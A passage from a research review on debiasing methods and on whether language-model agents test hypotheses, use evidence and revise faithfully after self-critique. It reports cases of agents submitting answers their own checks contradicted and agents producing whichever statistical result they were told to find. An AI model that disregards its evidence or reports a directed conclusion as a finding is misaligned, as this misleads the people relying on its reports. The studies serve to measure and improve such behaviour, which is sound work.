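If the technique works by bringing unused knowledge to mind, considering other alternatives should work as well as considering the exact opposite of one's view. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested this in three experiments on what people expect after explaining a hypothetical outcome. In an earlier study they describe, participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical,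 but explaining it made them think it more likely. Researchers already knew that explaining the opposite outcome as well reduced this bias, but there were several possible reasons for that.

Hirt and Markman used events with more than two possible outcomes to separate these reasons. In their example, a special-education pupil joins an ordinary class and may then improve, stay the same or get worse. Suppose Ann explains why the pupil might improve and Ben explains why he might get worse, and then both explain why he might stay the same.

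- If people split the difference between the outcomes they have explained, Ann will predict a better result than Ben.
- If explaining two outcomes just confuses people, both will choose the middle of the scale, with little confidence.
- If a second explanation prompts people to imagine further outcomes too, both will confidently predict whichever outcome is easiest to imagine.

The results favoured the idea that people imagine further outcomes. Judgments became less biased even when neither explanation involved the opposite outcome, and people considered possibilities they hadn't been asked about. The alternative also had to seem plausible for the bias to shrink. An assistant that thinks the library is open on Sundays might therefore learn more from considering that it opens only on the first Sunday of the month than from imagining that a flood has closed it.

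### When ten reasons work worse than two

Asking people for more reasons can increase their bias, which suggests that unused knowledge is not the whole explanation. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports two studies of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out. People were asked to list either two or ten thoughts about how an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two found it easy and showed no significant hindsight bias. Those who listed ten found it difficult, and their bias increased. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the event could have gone otherwise, even though they had listed more alternatives.

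Later experiments separated this feeling of difficulty from the thoughts themselves. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, some participants furrowed their brows, as people often do when they concentrate, while considering alternative outcomes. They rated the known outcome as more likely than participants who did not furrow their brows. Sanna and Schwarz (2003), in *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, asked people for either four or twelve thoughts about how the 2000 US presidential election, or a college football game, could have gone differently. Twelve thoughts increased the bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend went the other way.

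It can be reasonable to treat difficulty as evidence. If objections to false claims are usually easier to find than objections to true ones, a fruitless search should make a person somewhat more confident. The mistake is to ignore how many alternatives the person was asked to find. Ten are hard to find for almost any event, so struggling to find ten is very weak evidence about a particular event.

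This may also explain why Koriat and colleagues' volunteers benefited from listing every reason they could find. They could stop when they ran out, and averaged only about three reasons per question, counting those for and against both options. But the volunteers who had to write a single objection found even that hard, and their calibration still improved. Finding the task hard therefore does not always cancel the benefit, at least with general-knowledge questions.

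### Averaging two estimates from the same person

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, used the technique to get a second estimate with a different error from the first. In their example, the true value is 100 and the two estimates are 110 and 120, which are off by 10 and 20. Their average is 115, which is off by 15, the same error you would expect from picking one of the two at random. If the second estimate is 80 instead, it is still off by 20 but in the opposite direction, so the average is 95, which is off by only 5.

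Let e₁ and e₂ be the errors of the first and second estimates, positive when an estimate is too high. The error of the average is (e₁ + e₂)/2. If e₁ is 10, the average is closer to the truth than the first estimate whenever e₂ is between −30 and 10. So a second estimate on the other side of the truth can be almost three times as far off as the first and still help, while one on the same side helps only if it is closer to the truth.

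The same principle holds over many estimates. If both estimates are right on average and have the same mean squared error s², and their errors have correlation ρ, the mean squared error of their average is s²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging halves the mean squared error when the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and has no effect when they are identical (ρ = 1).

In the experiment, 101 students at the University of Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Then 50 of them looked at their first estimates again. Herzog and Hertwig told them to assume that each one was wrong, think of reasons why, work out whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. The other 51 simply estimated again.

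| Second estimate | Accuracy gain from averaging (percentage points) | The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, estimating again | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| Same person, assuming the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another person's first estimate | 7.1 | 17.6% |

When students assumed their first estimate of a date was wrong and made a second, most of the benefit came from averaging the two. The second estimates were not reliably better than the first, and averaging made 12 of the 50 students less accurate. Herzog and Hertwig found similar gains when people forecast the 2007 Swiss election from their own perspective and then from that of someone unlike them. This fits Hirt and Markman's finding that the alternative people consider need not be the opposite.

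Critics dispute the size of the advantage. Herzog and Hertwig measured each student's median improvement over the 40 questions. A student who repeats her first guess on more than half of them has a median improvement of zero, however much her other second guesses help. When critics reanalysed the data using measures that this repetition does not affect, the difference between the two groups disappeared. In their view, people may have some sense of when they can't improve on an answer, and pushing them to change it more often doesn't make the average more accurate. Averaging two guesses can still reduce error, but it is less clear that assuming the first guess is wrong improves the average more than simply guessing again.

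### Assigned and sincere dissent

Another way to bring the opposite view into a discussion is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters in two experiments, which she describes in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article in the magazine *Spirituality & Health*.

In one experiment, participants communicating by computer in groups of four decided how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000, and the other members' messages came from a program. In some groups everyone agreed. In others, one member argued for a much larger sum, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, with the same arguments in both cases. When participants later listed their thoughts about the case,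 those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts defending their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helps if the group knows what the devil's advocate really thinks. While the group discussed a management problem, an accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every condition. She was presented either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Groups with a devil's advocate knew that she agreed with the comments, knew that she disagreed, or did not know her opinion. Knowing the devil's advocate's opinion made no difference, and participants came up with more and better solutions only when the dissent seemed sincere.

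This is the human counterpart of the difference between performed and real doubt. However, the "sincere" dissenter was also an accomplice following a script, so the experiment varied only what the listeners believed about her. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't hope to change that person's mind. The experiment also measured the number and quality of people's ideas, not whether they reached a true conclusion.

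*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared how real disagreement and devil's advocacy affect a group's search for evidence. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, the researchers formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed, and some groups used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from seeking information that favoured their preferred option.

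### What should carry over to a language model

The backfire effect depends on a feeling of difficulty, so it should not carry over in its human form to a system that finds ten counter-arguments as easily as two. But such a system also loses the information that difficulty can provide. If a model can list ten objections to a right answer as easily as to a wrong one, the length of the list is no evidence either way. The model or its user may still take a long, easily written list as a sign that the answer is weak, which is the reverse of the effect Sanna and colleagues found.

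The unused-knowledge mechanism could well apply to language models, as Hills (2025) argues in *Could you be wrong*, because a first answer may leave out much of what the model could produce if asked. But asking can only bring out what the model has learned, so it can't replace checking the library's calendar.

The improvement in calibration that Koriat and colleagues found depended on people being overconfident to begin with. A model that says 75 per cent and is right 75 per cent of the time is already calibrated. If any objection, whatever its content, makes the model say 60 per cent instead, its average Brier score will worsen from 0.1875 to 0.21, the same score it would get by saying 90 per cent.

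Averaging works for estimates from any source, but only if their errors differ. Two estimates from one model may share the same mistake, even if the model is told to assume its first estimate was wrong. Herzog and Hertwig's method of counting would show how often the two fall on opposite sides of the truth.

Nemeth's results are the hardest to apply to language models, because they concern how people respond to someone they believe is sincere. A model that criticises its own answer because a prompt told it to is always playing an assigned role, and these experiments don't show whether that weakens the criticism's effect on the model. Her method is easier to adapt. Researchers can give a model the same objection word for word, change only the stated source (the model itself, a user or a devil's advocate), and see whether the answer changes.

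## Whether language models test their hypotheses and use what they find

A language model can keep a wrong hypothesis because it never ran a test that could refute it, or because it ran one and disregarded the result. In the library example, one assistant never opens the events calendar, while another opens it, sees no Sunday events and still answers "open". Researchers have mostly studied these two problems in separate experiments.

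### A guessing game with categories

Bertolazzi and colleagues built their version of Wason's game from WordNet, a database that sorts words into nested categories. The hidden rule is a broad category: animal, artifact, body part, food or plant. The model sees three examples from a narrower category inside it, such as three sense organs when the rule is "body part". It then has 20 turns. On each turn, it either guesses the rule or proposes three new items, along with its current hypothesis and its reason for choosing them. A separate copy of the same model reports whether all three items fit the rule and labels the test as positive or negative.

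Twelve models each played the same 100 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, at 75 per cent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model that did not write out long reasoning first, won 41 per cent. Models that ran a larger share of positive tests tended to win less often (correlation −0.779). Positive tests made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, against 66 to 82 per cent for the models without long reasoning. The pattern held within models too. For example, positive tests made up 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50 per cent in those it lost.

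In one of the games GPT-5.2-Chat won, the rule was "body part" and the examples were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. The model suspected that the rule was sensory organs, and tried three more unusual ones, which fitted. It then tried a retina, a cochlea and a neuron, expecting a "no" because a neuron is a cell and not an organ. It got a "no", but this was little help, since a neuron is not a body part in the relevant sense either. After another successful test with sense organs, it guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. The model ran the decisive test, with a heart, a kidney and a lung, two turns later, after the wrong guess had shown that its hypothesis was false. These fitted the rule, so it guessed "anatomical body parts" and won on turn seven.

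Klayman and Ha objected to counting negative tests because positive tests can also refute a hypothesis, depending on how it relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues deal with this by choosing the examples from a category inside the rule, so that the natural first hypothesis is too narrow and only a negative test can refute it. To check that this happened, they had GPT-5-Mini, one of the 12 models, compare the player's hypothesis with the true rule at every test. For nearly all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests.

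This turn-by-turn comparison also let them count the tests that refuted a hypothesis. The share of such tests ranged from 18 per cent for Llama-4-Maverick to 59 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, and it tended to be lower for models that ran a larger share of positive tests (correlation −0.937). Counting positive tests is therefore a reasonable measure of poor testing in this game, but only because the designers made most hypotheses too narrow.

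Refuting a hypothesis helps only if the model then thinks of a better one. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypotheses most often, but GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games. In lost games, models more often had hypotheses that partly overlapped with the rule, and strong models often resorted to rules about spelling or sound. GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92 per cent of the games it lost. Some of this may be because lost games are longer. They run for all 20 turns, while GPT-5.2-Chat won in fewer than six on average.

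One of its lost games, in which the rule was "artifact", includes both kinds of failure. The model ran good tests, and by turn 15 it had learned that desks, sofas and lamps fitted the rule and that rocks, trees and rivers did not. But it never guessed "man-made objects", and it made guesses that its own results had already ruled out. On turn 13 it guessed "contains the letter 'o'", although gear, spring and pulley had all fitted on turn 3. On turn 19 it guessed "countable nouns", although cat, dog and bird had failed on turn 15.

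### Newer models and controlled experiments

OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5.2-Chat, including GPT-6 Astra, and other tasks give some idea of how these newer models choose tests. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to find which variables directly affect an outcome, and limited how much the models could observe and experiment. Suppose A affects B, and B affects the outcome. If the model changes A and lets B change too, the outcome changes, as it might if A affected it directly. To tell the difference, the model has to hold B fixed while it changes A. The uncontrolled experiment is like testing 8-10-12 in Wason's game, because in each case both hypotheses predict the same result.

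GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to, and found exactly the right set of causes every time. Two other models that ran them unprompted succeeded in only 60 and 53 per cent of attempts, so controlled experiments are not enough. Three models that never ran one unprompted began to do so when the prompt included a five-step procedure, and succeeded in 87, 73 and 40 per cent of attempts. A larger budget improved the choice of test much less than the procedure did. Multiplying one agent's budget by 125 raised its success from 17 to 78 per cent, mostly because it tested more variables, but it still ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of attempts.

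Liu and colleagues attribute 94 per cent of the errors they could classify on their simpler, linear problems to the design of experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when given results from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when given results from uncontrolled ones. However, errors in designing experiments are hard to separate here from failures to use the evidence, because in 80 per cent of the linear attempts with stored observations, the agent had collected enough data to identify the causes statistically but never did the calculation.

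In puzzle games, too, current models act on a correct hypothesis much more reliably than they find one. In *Witness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored about 60 and GPT-6 Astra about 64 when they had to discover a game's rules by playing. Both scored about 98 when they were given the rules in writing.

### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what agents do with their results. It covers more than 25,000 runs by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B in eight scientific domains, ranging from routine molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Newer models have since superseded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures describe an earlier generation.

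In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectrum. Its candidate was an isopropyl ester. When it simulated the candidate's spectrum, one signal came from six hydrogen atoms, but the matching signal in the real spectrum came from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted that answer anyway, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

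The researchers checked how common such failures were in a sample of traces, which are written records of what an agent thought, did and observed. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces, never updated a belief in 71 per cent, and revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence in 26 per cent.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the tested models, labelled the traces. It read each trace in overlapping stretches of 20 messages and marked the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments. In a second pass it linked these items, for example connecting a piece of evidence to a judgment based on it. The percentages come from searching these links for fixed patterns. A trace counted as ignoring evidence if any piece of evidence in it had no link to anything later.

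This method probably makes agents look more careless than they were. Claude was instructed to leave out any link it was unsure of, and each missing link makes a result look unused. Claude could also miss links between messages that were far apart. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if it has even one unused result, including a list of files that needed no response, so agents that look up more things are more likely to be counted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest rate, 81 per cent, against 35 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, but it also made the most tool calls, performed best, and revised hypotheses after contrary evidence most often.

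The "never updated a belief" figure has a similar problem, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to update. A more relevant figure is the share of traces in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis and the agent neither revised it nor proposed an alternative. This was 23 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B.

Three experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of them. They agreed with each other 92.6 per cent of the time, but their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067 (0 is none and 1 is perfect). Kappa can be misleadingly low when reviewers approve almost everything, as they did here, but the experts still rarely agreed on which labels were wrong. Approving a label is also easier than arriving at the same one independently. The paper's appendix is inconsistent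 about how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised its hypothesis after contrary evidence. The figure is 4 per cent of traces in the text but 41 per cent in the table.

Ríos-García and colleagues also compared the effect of the model with that of its scaffold, the software that prompts it and runs its tools. They measured each model's reasoning ability with separate questions. Differences in this ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success on the tasks, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5 per cent. The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone will not fix the problem and that training has to target reasoning itself. But the percentages don't measure the models' use of evidence, and the comparison covered only two simple scaffolds.

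More demanding software can change how an agent records its reasoning. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent tie every change of belief to specific evidence. An ordinary planning agent formed and tested hypotheses, but never stated a belief and updated it against the results. The protocol made the agent do these last two steps as well. This doesn't show that its beliefs became more accurate, and the paper acknowledges that the agent may not have tested the hypotheses it was most confident in severely enough to overturn them.

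### Withdrawing and reversing the evidence

An observer can avoid interpreting traces by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with 18 multiple-choice questions about data from single cells. They made one version of each dataset without the evidence for the correct answer, another in which the evidence pointed to a different option, and a third with the cells and genes in a different order, which should have had no effect. Agents' answers changed no more often on the reordered version than when they repeated the original task.

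Their measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, is the share of runs in which the agent meets three conditions:

- It gives the correct answer with the original data.
- It changes its answer, or says that the data cannot settle the question, when the evidence is missing.
- It switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence points the other way.

In one question, agents had to identify which of four genes marks the endothelial cells that line blood vessels in tendon. The answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, and reversed it by swapping PECAM1's values with those of PAX7, another option. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". It also chose PECAM1 after the swap. All 16 runs by the agents answered the original question correctly, but only three met all the conditions.

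| Model | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | Evidence-grounded accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

The three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy but only 41 per cent evidence-grounded accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 belongs to the same generation as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Ríos-García and colleagues tested. The other four models are much newer, although GPT-6 Astra has since superseded the two GPT-5.6 models. With only 18 questions, each run three times, small differences between models mean little.

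Part of the gap comes from the answer format. Agents had to pick an option even when the evidence was missing, and an agent that knows what the other three genes do can reasonably pick the fourth. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", the Claude models chose it in 57 per cent of runs with missing evidence and never with intact data. The option hardly helped with reversed evidence, where it would be the wrong choice because the data do support an answer.

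To find out why agents resisted reversed evidence, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, in both the questions and the data. For the Claude models, accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent, close to guessing, while accuracy with the data fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. But the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent. The agents could evidently analyse the data. Their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have kept them from accepting the result, though the names may also have affected their analysis in other ways.

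### When it is rational to trust prior knowledge over the data

An agent that keeps its answer after seeing reversed evidence may be reasoning well, because datasets sometimes contain labelling errors and many earlier studies support, for example, PECAM1 as a marker of endothelial cells. Claude Sonnet 5 made this argument about RHO, a gene active in the eye's rod cells. When the data showed RHO active in cone cells instead, the model concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated". This conclusion was more or less right, because Zhang and Li had moved the values.

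Bayes' rule shows when this response is justified. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that a gene marks a certain cell type. The chance that the data would point to another gene is 0.5 per cent if the agent is right, because of a labelling error or some other fault, and 90 per cent if it is wrong. Data pointing to another gene should therefore lower the odds that the agent is right from 999 to 1 to about 5.6 to 1 (999 × 0.005 / 0.9). The agent should keep its answer but lower its confidence to about 85 per cent. If it had started only 70 per cent sure, the same data should reduce its confidence to about 1 per cent, and it should switch.

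Strong prior knowledge can therefore outweigh the data if it rests on plenty of independent evidence and an error in the data is plausible. It is less likely to do so when the question is about something that varies between samples, such as which type of cell is most common. Agents followed reversals of ordinary facts like these only slightly more often, in 67 per cent of runs. In most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. An agent that had weighed the data and found them untrustworthy should have said so. It could also have checked whether other genes typical of endothelial cells still appeared where they should, which would help distinguish a mislabelled gene from a real but unexpected result.

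Arithmetic is probably not the obstacle for current models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models compute the exact posterior when the problem determines it, although models answering without reasoning break Bayes' rule. But in a real dataset, the probability of a labelling error is not given, so the model has to estimate it.

Models are also better at accepting an unfamiliar hypothesis than at inventing one. In *SciGame*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) gave models four observations generated either by a well-known scientific law or by an altered version of it. When GPT-6 Astra had to work out the formula itself, it recovered the real law exactly in 67 per cent of runs, but no model ever recovered an altered one. When the task supplied a formula that covered both versions, GPT-6 Astra found the altered law in 88 per cent of runs and the real one in 82 per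 cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting altered ones, but GPT-6 Astra accepted them readily once it had both to compare. The altered formulas may also be harder to work out from four observations.

### Agents that attack their own claims

Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that agents have made it very easy to produce plausible analyses, and equally easy to try to refute them. They propose that a claim from an agent's data analysis should count as complete only when it comes with the best attempt to refute it.

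They illustrate the danger with two agents that analysed the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both agents could choose, within defensible limits, which people to include and which other factors to adjust for, and each produced the result it was told to find. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 units of vitamin D, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second found essentially no difference.

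The findings conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's interval runs from 0.05 points lower to 0.06 points higher. This range includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first agent reported. The second agent was also doing roughly what a critic would do, searching for an analysis in which the claim fails. A critic that reports only that the effect disappeared can therefore mislead as badly as an agent that reports only its successes. To be useful, a critic has to use analyses that could detect the effect if it is real, and report every analysis it tried.

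Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, as evidence that automated attacks on hypotheses are feasible. POPPER derives predictions from a hypothesis, tests them in sequence, and converts each result into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the effect the test looks for does not exist. It multiplies the e-values to combine the evidence. If no such effects exist, the running product has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the system runs. In a comparison, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians and much faster. But the guarantee covers only chance, so passing a test does not establish the hypothesis if the prediction could come true for some other reason. POPPER also works only with existing databases, whereas Fa and Culjak want agents to design new experiments that could distinguish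 between rival explanations.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes two kinds of record. Each agent would keep a lasting account of its beliefs and revise it throughout an investigation, and a central repository would register every AI-generated hypothesis before it is tested. Registration would make it harder to report a successful hypothesis while omitting the many that failed. It would not make an agent choose better tests, and an agent could still attribute a registered hypothesis's failure to bad data.

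## Self-critique, and whether the criticism causes the revision

An assistant often has no calendar or dataset to check, but it can still write a criticism of its own answer (self-critique) and then a new answer (a revision). The revision may be better even if the criticism didn't help, because a model that answers again will sometimes do better by luck.

When a model gives a wrong answer, criticizes it and then gives the right answer, a reader can't tell from that sequence whether the criticism caused the correction. Suppose a model says that a train leaving at 9:40 and taking 95 minutes arrives at 11:05. It could write a vague criticism, redo the whole sum without using it, and get the right time, 11:15. A model can also find the fault without repairing it, for example by objecting to 11:05 and then answering 11:25.

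### How revision changes accuracy

Revision can raise accuracy only by repairing wrong answers, and lower it only by spoiling right ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out the accounting:

Change in accuracy = (share wrong × share of those repaired) − (share right × share of those spoiled)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. On reconsidering, it corrects 4 of its 20 wrong answers and makes 8 of its 80 right answers wrong, so accuracy falls to 76 per cent. Accuracy falls even though the model corrects a fifth of its wrong answers and loses only a tenth of its right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If it had started with 50 right answers, the same rates would have raised accuracy by 5 points. To break even at 80 per cent accuracy, a model must correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which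 it makes right answers wrong. At 95 per cent accuracy, it must do so at 19 times the rate.

Two of Zhang's results show how much the gain from revision depends on initial accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35 per cent of its errors on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The smaller model changed 19 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with only 5 per cent for the larger model. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because the smaller model started with 17 per cent of its answers right and the larger one with 89 per cent. The smaller model normally scores far above 17 per cent on GSM8K when it can write out its working, so much of its gain may come from a second chance to solve the problem.

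The same accounting shows what happens when a model just answers again. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and suppose its second answer doesn't depend on its first. The chance of going from wrong to right is (1 − p) × p, and the chance of going from right to wrong is p × (1 − p). These are equal, so accuracy stays the same on average. A model with an 80 per cent chance on each of 100 questions would repair about 16 of its 20 errors and spoil about 16 of its 80 right answers. It would repair 80 per cent of its errors without finding any faults, so a high repair rate means little unless the model also spoils few right answers.

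On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus came close to this pattern, correcting 27 wrong answers and spoiling 31 right ones. OLMo-3-7B also had equal totals, with 533 right answers before and after revision, but only because no answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The software kept the old answer unless the model's output explicitly called for a change.

### From early optimism to mixed results

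In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. A year later, Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, which reported gains on a range of tasks when a model alternately criticised and rewrote its own output, without any further training. Later in 2023, however, Huang and colleagues found that models got worse at reasoning problems when they reconsidered their answers without outside feedback. They also pointed out that some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

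Zhang's study is a broader version of this test, covering 29 open-weight models. On BoolQ, GSM8K and a set of questions about cause and correlation, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and question set. It also produced some large gains, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56 to 84 per cent on the causal questions. The study leaves out the leading commercial models, which get more of these questions right at first, so revision could turn more of their right answers into wrong ones.

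The wording of the request matters too. Eleven of the models reconsidered the same first answers to BoolQ under five different instructions, all of which lowered accuracy on average. The neutral instruction, which told the model to double-check and to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered accuracy the least. When the instruction encouraged switching more strongly, the additional changes made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

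A system could instead learn when to revise. Zhang trained small classifiers to make that decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81 to 72 per cent, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86. But on the causal questions, using the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B eliminated the entire gain from revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, because the surviving records don't always show that the classifiers were tested on new questions.

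### What models do when they reconsider

Reasoning models often reconsider their answers without being asked. They reach an answer partway through the chain of thought, write something like "let me double-check", and keep reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this changed the answer for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another model to find each answer in the chain of thought, then compared it with the next. More than 90 per cent of the reflections between answers confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one.

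These percentages understate how useful reflection is, because if a model's first answer is usually right, even a perfect checker will mostly confirm it. The share of errors that reflection removes is more informative. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent, so reflection had removed about a fifth of the errors the model would otherwise have made. Across the eight models, reflection raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and used 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens.

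*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in checks on intermediate steps, 85 to 95 per cent of which only confirmed the earlier step. The share of steps devoted to reflection was also highest on the easiest of four problem sets, where the models had the fewest errors to find.

Preventing such reflections is one way to test whether they matter. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, blocked the word "wait" whenever a model gave it a low probability. This shortened the output of five models by 8 to 19 per cent and left accuracy nearly unchanged. The method did not block the reflections that the model was most likely to write, so the result shows that many reflections are dispensable, but not that all of them are.

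Kang and colleagues also tested whether examples of successful correction teach a model to correct itself. They fine-tuned two small models on worked solutions and varied the share that included a corrected error from 0 to 100 per cent. Whatever the share, the models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time. In another experiment, training on solutions with more reflection raised final accuracy by about 4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

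### Repeating the same mistake

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) gave eight models a more open task than solving mathematics problems, which have one right answer. The models had to produce questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, where each question has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. The best-known question says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and asks for the price of the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. The models had to invent new questions of this kind or find existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three of the eight models also judged the results.

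The models then learned which of their questions had failed, explained why, wrote themselves advice and tried again. The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent. But they retried only the failed questions, so they couldn't make a valid one invalid, and some of the new attempts were bound to succeed by luck.

To test for luck, Weatherhead and colleagues also asked the models to replace the failed questions without any advice. The models failed 143 times on this plain retry, 146 times when given keywords as advice, 150 times with step-by-step instructions, and 128 times with an explanation of the mistake. Only the explanation did noticeably better than the plain retry, and its advantage was not statistically significant for six of the eight models.

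Of the 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85 per cent) failed in the same way as the first. Chance alone would have produced about 75 per cent, because a few kinds of failure were very common. The excess suggests that the models' explanations did little to help them avoid the original mistake. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, chose a riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. It wrote that the riddle was not part of the test, although it is one of the standard questions. On its second attempt, it chose the same riddle and gave the same argument.

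### The same error in someone else's text

A model might miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it, or because it has that knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it has the knowledge but isn't using it.

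Tsui's measure of the gap, the "blind spot", is

Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own text / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On average, 14 models that were not trained as reasoning models recovered from an error in their own text 64.5 per cent less often than from the same error in the user's message. Reasoning models had little or no gap.

When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89 per cent on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy after errors in its own text rose from 57 to 90 per cent, almost matching the reasoning model built from it. The word evidently led models to use knowledge they already had. But every item in this test contained an error, so the test could not measure whether "Wait" also leads models to change right answers to wrong ones. Zhang's results with forceful instructions are a reason to measure both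 kinds of change before adding "Wait" to every answer.

Errors that Tsui inserted may also be easier to spot than the ones models make. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. The test doesn't show whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or again failed to use it.

### Testing whether the criticism causes the revision

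A faithful revision is one that the stated criticism or evidence actually caused, so that it would differ if someone removed or changed that reason. Suppose the library assistant answers "open", writes that the hours may have changed for the winter, and revises its answer to "closed". An experimenter can return to the point just before the revision and change what the model reads:

- **Remove the critique.** The model sees its first answer and the same instruction to revise, but not the sentence about winter hours.
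- **Replace the critique.** The model sees a general hint to check its work, or an irrelevant objection, such as that the library's name is misspelled.
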